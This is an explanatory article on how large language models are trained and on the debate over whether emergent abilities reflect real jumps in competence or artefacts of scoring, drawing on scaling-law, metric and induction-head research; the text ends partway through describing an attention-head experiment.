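# Emergent abilities and generalisation in large AI models: what algorithm, data and training do and do not explain

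## What goes into a trained AI model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Its core is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values for the parameters and have a computer adjust them over trillions of words of text to improve the predictions. Models made this way translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, although no engineer programmed these abilities. Some abilities show up only in larger models. Others appear when a user puts a few worked examples into a prompt, and many carry over to problems that the training text did not contain.

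People usually explain such abilities by naming an algorithm, data and a training procedure. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on what each of these does, and a single step of training involves most of them.

### One sentence, one training step

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the line "So long and thanks for all" as a teaching example. A program separate from the network first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each number into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

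The architecture determines the form of the computation in the layers before training sets any parameter. Most large language models use some version of the transformer, whose distinctive part is attention. In a text containing "thanks for", a unit called an attention head computes a vector called the query at the position of "for". It also computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token up to that point. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the number of components in the key. It converts the resulting scores, one per token, into weights that add up to 1, and its output is the average of the values under those weights. If "thanks" gets most of the weight, information about "thanks" moves to the position of "for". Each layer has many heads, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Training, rather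 than an engineer, sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, and so determines which words get the most weight.

The last layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin use a vocabulary of only four words to make the arithmetic easy to follow. After "So long and thanks for", their imaginary network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

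The next word in the text is "all". The loss, the number that training lowers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which here is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of 1, the loss would have been 0. If the correct word had been "that", the loss would have been 2.5. The same pass also gives probabilities for "long" after "So", "and" after "So long", and so on, and the training program averages the losses over all positions in a batch of many texts.

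Then comes gradient descent. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, works out for every parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These slopes together are the gradient, and the learning rule moves all the parameters a little way against it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The slope of the loss with respect to each of the four scores is that word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. This gives −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the others. If one step subtracted these slopes from the scores, the probability of "all" would rise to 0.64 and the loss would fall to 0.45. Real steps are much smaller, and they change the scores only by changing the parameters, which are also used for every other text in the corpus.

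With enough text, this procedure rewards learning more than stock phrases. A network lowers its loss on "The square root of 4 is" by getting the arithmetic right, and on "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" by storing the author's name. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it may also learn to associate professors with men from text such as "The professor said that he".

### Pretraining and post-training

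In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then post-train the model. In instruction tuning, they train it with the same kind of loss on a collection of requests paired with good responses. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers, one of which people have marked as better, and adjust the parameters to favour that answer. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers to problems, for example in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

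Few companies publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The larger model was trained first on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. The team then merged two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, and trained the result on long documents. Three kinds of post-training followed. The whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, and 47 of those days came before post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining.

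### Three lists of ingredients

The phrase "algorithm, data and training procedure" fits this account only loosely. The data are the texts, and the training procedure consists of the loss, the learning rule, its settings, the parameters' starting values and the order of the texts. "Algorithm" is ambiguous because people use it for the architecture, for the learning rule, and sometimes for the finished model.

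The version best known among policymakers replaces the training procedure with computing power, or compute. Ben Buchanan named it the "AI triad" in 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarises it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The same paper describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters. But training produces those parameters, so an "algorithm" that already contains them cannot also be one of the inputs that explain them.

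In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) keep the triad but define it more carefully. They count the code for both architecture and training method as algorithms, and add the people who do the work as a further input. They focus on compute because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count and withhold them much more easily than data or code. Such a list of inputs can be useful to regulators without helping to explain a model's abilities.

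In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the theorists Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a list that is closer to the mathematics. It has four components: the architecture; the data; the task, meaning the objective that scores the network's performance on the data; and the learning rule, which includes the settings of gradient descent and the method for choosing the starting parameters. Compute is not listed separately because it follows from the size of the network and the length of training. Everything that developers fix before training starts can be called the *recipe*: the architecture, data and training procedure, including the amount of compute.

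### What the lists leave unstated

Simon and colleagues specify a bell curve from which the computer draws the starting parameters, but not the draw itself, which depends on the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting values and the order in which the texts arrive. A recipe that does not specify the seed therefore describes a population of possible models. Researchers sometimes sample from such a population on purpose. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a group at Stanford trained five small and five medium-sized copies of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on one corpus with a different seed for each copy. More often, researchers treat the variation as a nuisance. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes three runs of each reference recipe and uses the standard deviation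 of their losses as "seed noise".

A description of the algorithm and data also leaves out decisions made during training. The Olmo team evaluated merged models before choosing which version to continue training, and ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates. The finished model therefore depends partly on the tests the team ran on unfinished versions and on the results they hoped to see.

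A model's output also depends on how it is used. Sastry and colleagues separate development from deployment, but none of the lists includes the conditions of use as an ingredient. A trained network only supplies probabilities, and a separate rule has to pick each token. Always picking the most likely one gives the same text every time. The usual rule divides the scores by a number called the temperature, then draws a token at random from the resulting probabilities. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. The prompt matters even more, including the part that users do not see. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the standing instructions that Anthropic placed before every conversation with its model Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words.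 Strictly speaking, a test therefore reveals an ability of the model combined with a prompt and a rule for choosing tokens.

### What the scaling law predicts

One property of a trained model follows from the recipe with surprising regularity. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

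L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The five constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to finished runs, not from theory. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They fitted the curve to 240 data points recovered from a published figure and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

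These values allow a comparison of two models that took roughly the same compute to train, at approximately six operations per parameter per token. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13, or about 2.00. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their analysis, had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text. Its loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. These losses mean that Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of 13.9 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for Gopher (geometric mean over tokens).

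Although that sounds small, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula does not predict this gain, because it gives only the average loss over every token in a vast mixture of text and has no term for particular subjects or skills, such as chemistry, French or long division. Predicting a single ability requires further assumptions about how that ability depends on the loss.

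### Inside and outside the training distribution

The formula describes loss on text from the training distribution, which is the source from which the training examples are sampled. A distribution is defined by the kinds of examples it contains and how often each kind occurs. Examples from the training distribution are in-distribution, even if they were not in the training data. Inputs that differ systematically from it are out-of-distribution. For a network trained to add numbers of up to five digits, a new pair of five-digit numbers is in-distribution, while a pair of ten-digit numbers is out-of-distribution.

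The scaling law is also fitted to data, and in one test its good fit to existing runs was weak evidence of how well it would predict much larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the law to all of Hoffmann's runs at fixed compute budgets and got a close match, even for the largest runs. They then fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and used it to predict the rest, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were less accurate, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. Their own formula, which also accounts for the number of texts in each training step, extrapolated better.

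For a language model the boundary is much harder to draw. Simon and colleagues call the source of the data unknown, and note that no one has yet found a simple description of real data distributions. If a developer releases the training text, as the Olmo team did, researchers can check whether a test question occurs in it. It is harder to tell whether the text contains questions of the same kind, and much of the dispute over generalisation is about that.

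### Three senses of "account for"

To say that the ingredients account for an ability can mean three different things.

- The recipe *determines* the ability if running it again, with the same seed, would produce a model that has the ability.
- The recipe allows us to *predict* the ability if someone could tell from it, before training, that the model will have the ability.
- The recipe *explains* the ability if it shows why training led there and which changes to the ingredients would have prevented it.

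Once the seed is given, training is a fixed computation, apart from small rounding differences between runs on parallel hardware. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and see complexity as the obstacle. But a person could know the whole recipe and still have no way to find out what the model can do except to train it and look. Similarly, the scaling law predicts loss, but it remains unknown why loss falls as a power of N and D, or why the exponents have the values they have. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to supply such reasons, but others doubt that it will.

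These distinctions bear on three puzzles. The first is why some abilities appear suddenly. The scaling law is smooth, yet on some tests models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then they do well. Abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones are *emergent* in the sense that became standard in 2022. They cause practical problems for developers. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to compare data mixtures cheaply by using small models, but on certain tasks such models can perform at chance whatever the mixture, so the team had to devise substitute measures.

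Another is in-context learning, in which a model does better on a problem when the prompt includes two or three solved ones. This doesn't involve gradient descent, because the parameters stay the same and only the activity inside the network changes. Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can help.

The puzzle of generalisation is older than language models. Gradient descent lowers a network's loss on its training examples, and a large enough network could do this by memorising them. Yet trained networks tend to do well on new examples, better than classical learning theory can guarantee, and sometimes on kinds of problems that were not in their training data.

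## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the measurement make it look so?

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems can have properties that nobody could predict from precise knowledge of their parts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to AI and gave the standard definition of emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, because those scores stay flat near the level of guessing.

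### The survey of 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly collected results that others had published for model families such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. One of their graphs shows scores on an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. The test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and each prompt contains two solved problems and a new one. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores rose sharply. Wei places the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters in a blog post of the following year, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. LaMDA models stayed near zero until they reached 68 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions right, according to *Language Models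 are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing the family.

The position of the jump is partly a matter of judgement. The 2022 survey puts it at 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and 175 billion for four- and five-digit sums. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the same survey, describes GPT-3's multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion and jumping after that. GPT-3 has no model between those two sizes, so the choice between them depends on which sums one includes and how far above zero a score must be.

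The survey also covers techniques that help only larger models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat direct answers only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Instruction tuning worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But for eight-digit addition, training a model to write down its intermediate results already helped at 40 million parameters.

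People cared about abilities that appear suddenly because a developer who sees a model fail at a task can't be sure that a larger model of the same kind will fail too. For example, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they proposed building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the basic design, and the 540-billion-parameter version clearly beat chance.

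Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. They wrote that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-bench tasks they measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual score, and found that the loss was improving in small models whose scores had not improved. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

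### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this suspicion into a rival explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They start from the observation that loss falls smoothly with scale. If the loss on a token falls smoothly, the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct token rises smoothly.

If a test awards a point only when all *k* tokens of an answer are right, and each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a model earns the point with probability *p*ᵏ. On five-token answers, three models with *p* of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 would score about 0.08, 0.33 and 0.77. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises *p* by a third but multiplies the score by about four. Counting the wrong tokens in each answer instead gives the same models averages of 2, 1 and 0.25, in direct proportion to their error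 rates.

The effect is easier to see in an invented family of models whose loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
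| 100 billion | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

Nothing sudden happens to any model in this family. But a graph of the fourth column is flat for the first two sizes and then rises steeply, while the last column falls steadily across all sizes.

A small test makes the flat part look flatter. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent. The model with 1 billion parameters, which gets 0.7 per cent of answers right, would score zero on such a test about half the time. The smallest model would be expected to get only one answer right in about 22,000 questions. A model that scores zero would appear to lack the ability, even if it has it to a slight degree. Large gaps between model sizes also make the improvement look more sudden. Without the 10-billion-parameter model, the score in the table jumps from 0.007 to 0.29.

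Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. When a model adds two numbers, a wrong carry also makes the next digit wrong. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than *p*ᵏ predicts, so the formula gives the general shape of the curve rather than exact values.

The argument is different for multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If it gives the correct option a probability of 0.26 and a wrong one 0.27, it scores 0. If 0.02 moves from the wrong option to the correct one, it scores 1. This scoring rule explains an abrupt change on one question. But for the average over thousands of questions to jump, many of them would have to change from 0 to 1 at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain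 why they would.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy showed the familiar jump on problems with four- or five-digit answers. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and found steady improvement instead. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*ᵏ predicts. This is good evidence that the small models' true accuracy was above zero. It is weaker evidence about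 the shape of the curve where the jump lies, because the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26.

Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics, and found possible emergent abilities under at most five of them. Among the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand for *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, more than 92 per cent of the BIG-bench cases appeared under either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

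According to the survey, some sudden rises could also be due to chance. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, which allows up to 88,000 combinations, and someone who searches through that many graphs will find a few such rises.

For the last test, the team deliberately produced "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted only the images whose error lay below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a series was right. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They don't establish whether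 any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they leave open that others are genuine.

### Scores, competence and foresight

The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "emergence" combines three: that a score jumps, that the model's underlying competence jumps, and that nobody could have foreseen the jump. Some of these can be true while others are false. In the invented family above, the score jumps while competence improves steadily, and anyone who knew the loss curve and the length of the answers could have calculated the result in advance. A real change can also be both abrupt and predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

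Wei defends all three claims in his replies to the critics, with varying success. On scores, he argues that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them even though it is close. He is right, and this matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a program that works has very different effects from one that almost works. But his argument defends the importance of the jump in the score, which Schaeffer and colleagues never denied when they explained why the jump appears.

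Wei points to tasks where competence shows a break even on smoother measures. When models transliterate words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the correct answer has a large kink. On some other tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the exact score. He also cites tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. A steady rise in *p* cannot explain these cases, because *p*ᵏ would never fall. They are evidence that competence does not always grow steadily, although a dip followed by a recovery is not quite the same as an ability that appears from nothing. The random seed also matters, because models trained with the same recipe can fall into two clusters, one with an ability and one without it, even under a continuous metric.

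Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures on small models could predict exact scores on large ones. This was a fair challenge, because showing afterwards that a jump fits a smooth curve is much easier than predicting where it will occur. Researchers have since made such predictions for some tests, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports, so the challenge is now weaker.

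### Thresholds in the loss

The hardest of these questions to settle is whether competence itself can have a threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) approached it by comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks after roughly every 43 billion tokens.

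Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The team also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on no more than 500 billion tokens each. All of them remained near chance on those four tests, while the 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored higher. The scores therefore depended on the loss, which a developer can lower with more text as well as with more parameters.

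Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The scaling law predicts a planned model's loss, so once researchers know the loss threshold for an ability, they can work out how large a model has to be to cross it. But they learn the threshold only when some model has crossed it. Before that, all models perform at chance, and researchers cannot tell from the results where improvement will start.

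To test whether the scoring had created the threshold, Du and colleagues used continuous metrics. On MMLU and C-Eval they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and this too began to rise only when the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score had been improving before then, but they explain why this need not mean that the models were learning the subject. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. If each option is equally likely to be correct, a model that always gives "A" a probability of 1 averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Both models give the same probabilities whatever the question is. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75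 without learning anything about the subject, and only scores below 0.75 would show any knowledge. In the experiment, the models' scores fell below 0.75 when the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA result. They infer from the size of the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks plotted, and the jump remains. Because the criticism depends on this inference, it is plausible but not proven. It is more certain that a continuous metric can hide a threshold, just as a discontinuous one can make a threshold appear where there is none.

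The experiment has limits. The team writes that scores above chance climb "gradually", so the threshold marks where improvement starts rather than a sudden leap to mastery. They checked continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, not on GSM8K, where a solution takes several steps and the *p*ᵏ argument applies most naturally. The figure of 2.2 depends on their corpus and how they split text into tokens, so it can't be carried over to other models.

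Other evidence for abrupt changes comes from watching one model as it trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary range, shifted abruptly and together. Partly because of results like this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. A sudden change during one training run is not emergence in the 2022 sense, which compares models of different scale, but it does show that steady training can change a model abruptly.

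### What else the test measures

A low score may also mean that a model has the relevant knowledge but cannot handle the test's format. Most of the tasks in the 2022 survey put worked examples in the prompt, so a model had to infer the task from them before it could use what it knew. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argue that this confounds the results. Larger models are better at learning from a prompt, and that skill alone could produce apparent jumps on many unrelated tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends testing a model without examples in the prompt before claiming that an ability is emergent.

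If Lu and colleagues are right, there are fewer separate emergent abilities than Wei's long list suggests. But a model that can do a task after seeing three examples still has that ability under those conditions, and how it came to learn from examples still needs explaining. Tracing an ability to in-context learning also does not show that anyone controls it, although TU Darmstadt, the university that led the study, drew the much broader conclusion in August 2024 that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all".

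A related experiment altered the models instead of the prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examine what happens when developers prepare a model for the kind of test it will face. This is different from cheating, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. A developer might add question-and-answer text to pretraining, for example, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers took models trained before November 2023, which had probably had little such preparation, and trained them further on multiple-choice questions from tests other than MMLU. At several stages they estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed to rise above chance on MMLU:

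| Practice questions | Pretraining compute at which MMLU scores leave chance (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold fell by a factor of 23, from the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of a model with 410 million. The jump also faded. A straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in scores with no practice, and 95 per cent after 64,000 questions.

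For MMLU, the practice probably mainly revealed an ability the small models already had, because the full practice set has about 30 million tokens, which is very little for learning the exam's 57 subjects. The threshold moved in a similar way for GSM8K, but teaching is a more plausible explanation there, because the practice material was 600,000 mathematics problems and may well have taught the models some mathematics.

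Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree with Du rather than Schaeffer about the effect of the metric. When models had no practice, the jump on MMLU remained even with the Brier score. Changing the form of the question did smooth the curve. MMLU normally lists four lettered options and asks for one. In a cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each answer. With this format, scores rose more evenly with compute, even when the researchers counted only right and wrong answers. Small models seem to know some of the material but be unable to handle lettered options, and they strongly tend to choose "A".

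The form of the question can't fully explain the threshold, however. Du and colleagues also tested their models on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions and worked examples much like those of MMLU, and there the models improved from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires outside knowledge. Models may therefore need both some knowledge of the subject and some skill with the format before their MMLU scores rise, and practice with the format provides only the skill.

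### Why progress between releases is different

When ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve completely, came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored close to zero. By November the best models solved most of it. A graph of these scores looks much like the ones in the 2022 survey, but it plots them against time rather than scale. Showing that an ability emerges with scale requires comparing models that differ in scale and are otherwise as alike as possible. Between releases, developers also change the training data, the post-training, sometimes the architecture, and the software through which the model takes the test. Any of these changes could have raised the scores, with or without a larger model.

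Older results suggest how large such effects can be. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM was trained with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody has run the expensive experiments needed to separate the two.

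Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made a broader comparison, of 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than earlier ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on each type of task, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance. They could also recreate the original gap among the older models by giving only some of them this training. On these two tests, then, the newer models' apparent advantage came mostly from preparation that the older models could match with little extra training.

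It does not follow that the gains on ARC-AGI-3 have the same cause, or that they are unreal. A model that solves new problems has made progress, whatever produced the gain. To find out whether scale was responsible, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with one of the 2026 recipes and test them all on ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions.

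## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

A test score can show that a model has gained an ability, but not what its network now computes differently. To find that out, researchers compare how checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, process the same text. One of the best-understood cases is a pair of attention heads that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

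### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. Call "Mrs" A and "Dursley" B (treating each as one token), so that the model has read A B ... A and has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers can do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends at every position to the token just before it, and adds information about that token to the vector. The vector at B now carries the information that A came before it.
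2. In a later layer, the *induction head* computes a query at the second A. This query matches the key of any position whose preceding token was A, so most of the attention goes to B.
3. The value at B carries the identity of B. The induction head copies it to the position of the second A, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The procedure works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in the training data, so it is a general rule rather than a store of memorised phrases. It can also make predictions worse. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Once induction heads had formed, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

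Olsson's team followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gave the correct 50th. The difference then stayed the same for the rest of training and was similar in small and large models. Induction heads also formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

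That coincidence in time could have another cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each key include part of the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to do what normally takes two. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and with about 15 checkpoints per run the timing was imprecise.

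Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data instead. They estimated which texts contributed most to induction heads in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and retrained versions with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing highly influential texts, up to 10 per cent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those texts made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect. The influential texts were highly repetitive, often LaTeX or XML code. The models benefited more from context when the heads were stronger. But the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential texts, which suggests that such data mainly affect when the heads form.

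Predicting later tokens better and learning a task from a few examples are different abilities. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave models prompts with ten worked examples and switched off groups of heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more damage than removing random ones, as long as the researchers kept the heads that carry a summary of the task. These task-summary heads mattered much more. In Pythia models, induction heads strengthened sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas task-summary heads strengthened gradually from about step 16,000, and many of them had been induction heads earlier. One part of an ability can therefore appear abruptly while other parts develop slowly.

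### The same ability at different times

Induction heads form in most language models at about the same stage of training, but the timing of other abilities is less regular. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The models were tested on four tasks: copying a string of digits, completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name to finish a sentence. In the last task, for example, John and Mary go to a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient.

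Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. Baherwani's team counted an ability as having emerged if the correct token was the model's most likely choice at the end of training. They defined the *point of emergence* as the first training step at which the correct token was the most likely choice. Because most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they estimated this point as halfway between the first checkpoint that succeeded and the one before it.

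All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded at the copying task, but some smaller ones never did. The training step at which the ability appeared varied widely with the seed, but larger models reached it earlier on average. This connects jumps during training with emergence in the 2022 sense. The Pythia models all train for the same number of steps, so if small models tend to need longer to acquire an ability, training will end before some of them have it. A researcher who compared only the finished models would then call the ability emergent.

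The probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of training before the point of emergence, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, and the change may have been gradual within that interval. Different prompts for the same task also had different points of emergence, so the average over a whole benchmark would rise less steeply than the curve for one prompt.

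To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the checkpoint just before the leap, but gave one attention head the attention weights it would have at the checkpoint just after. They left everything else, including the values, unchanged. They did this for each head, picked the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced the attention weights of all 16 together.

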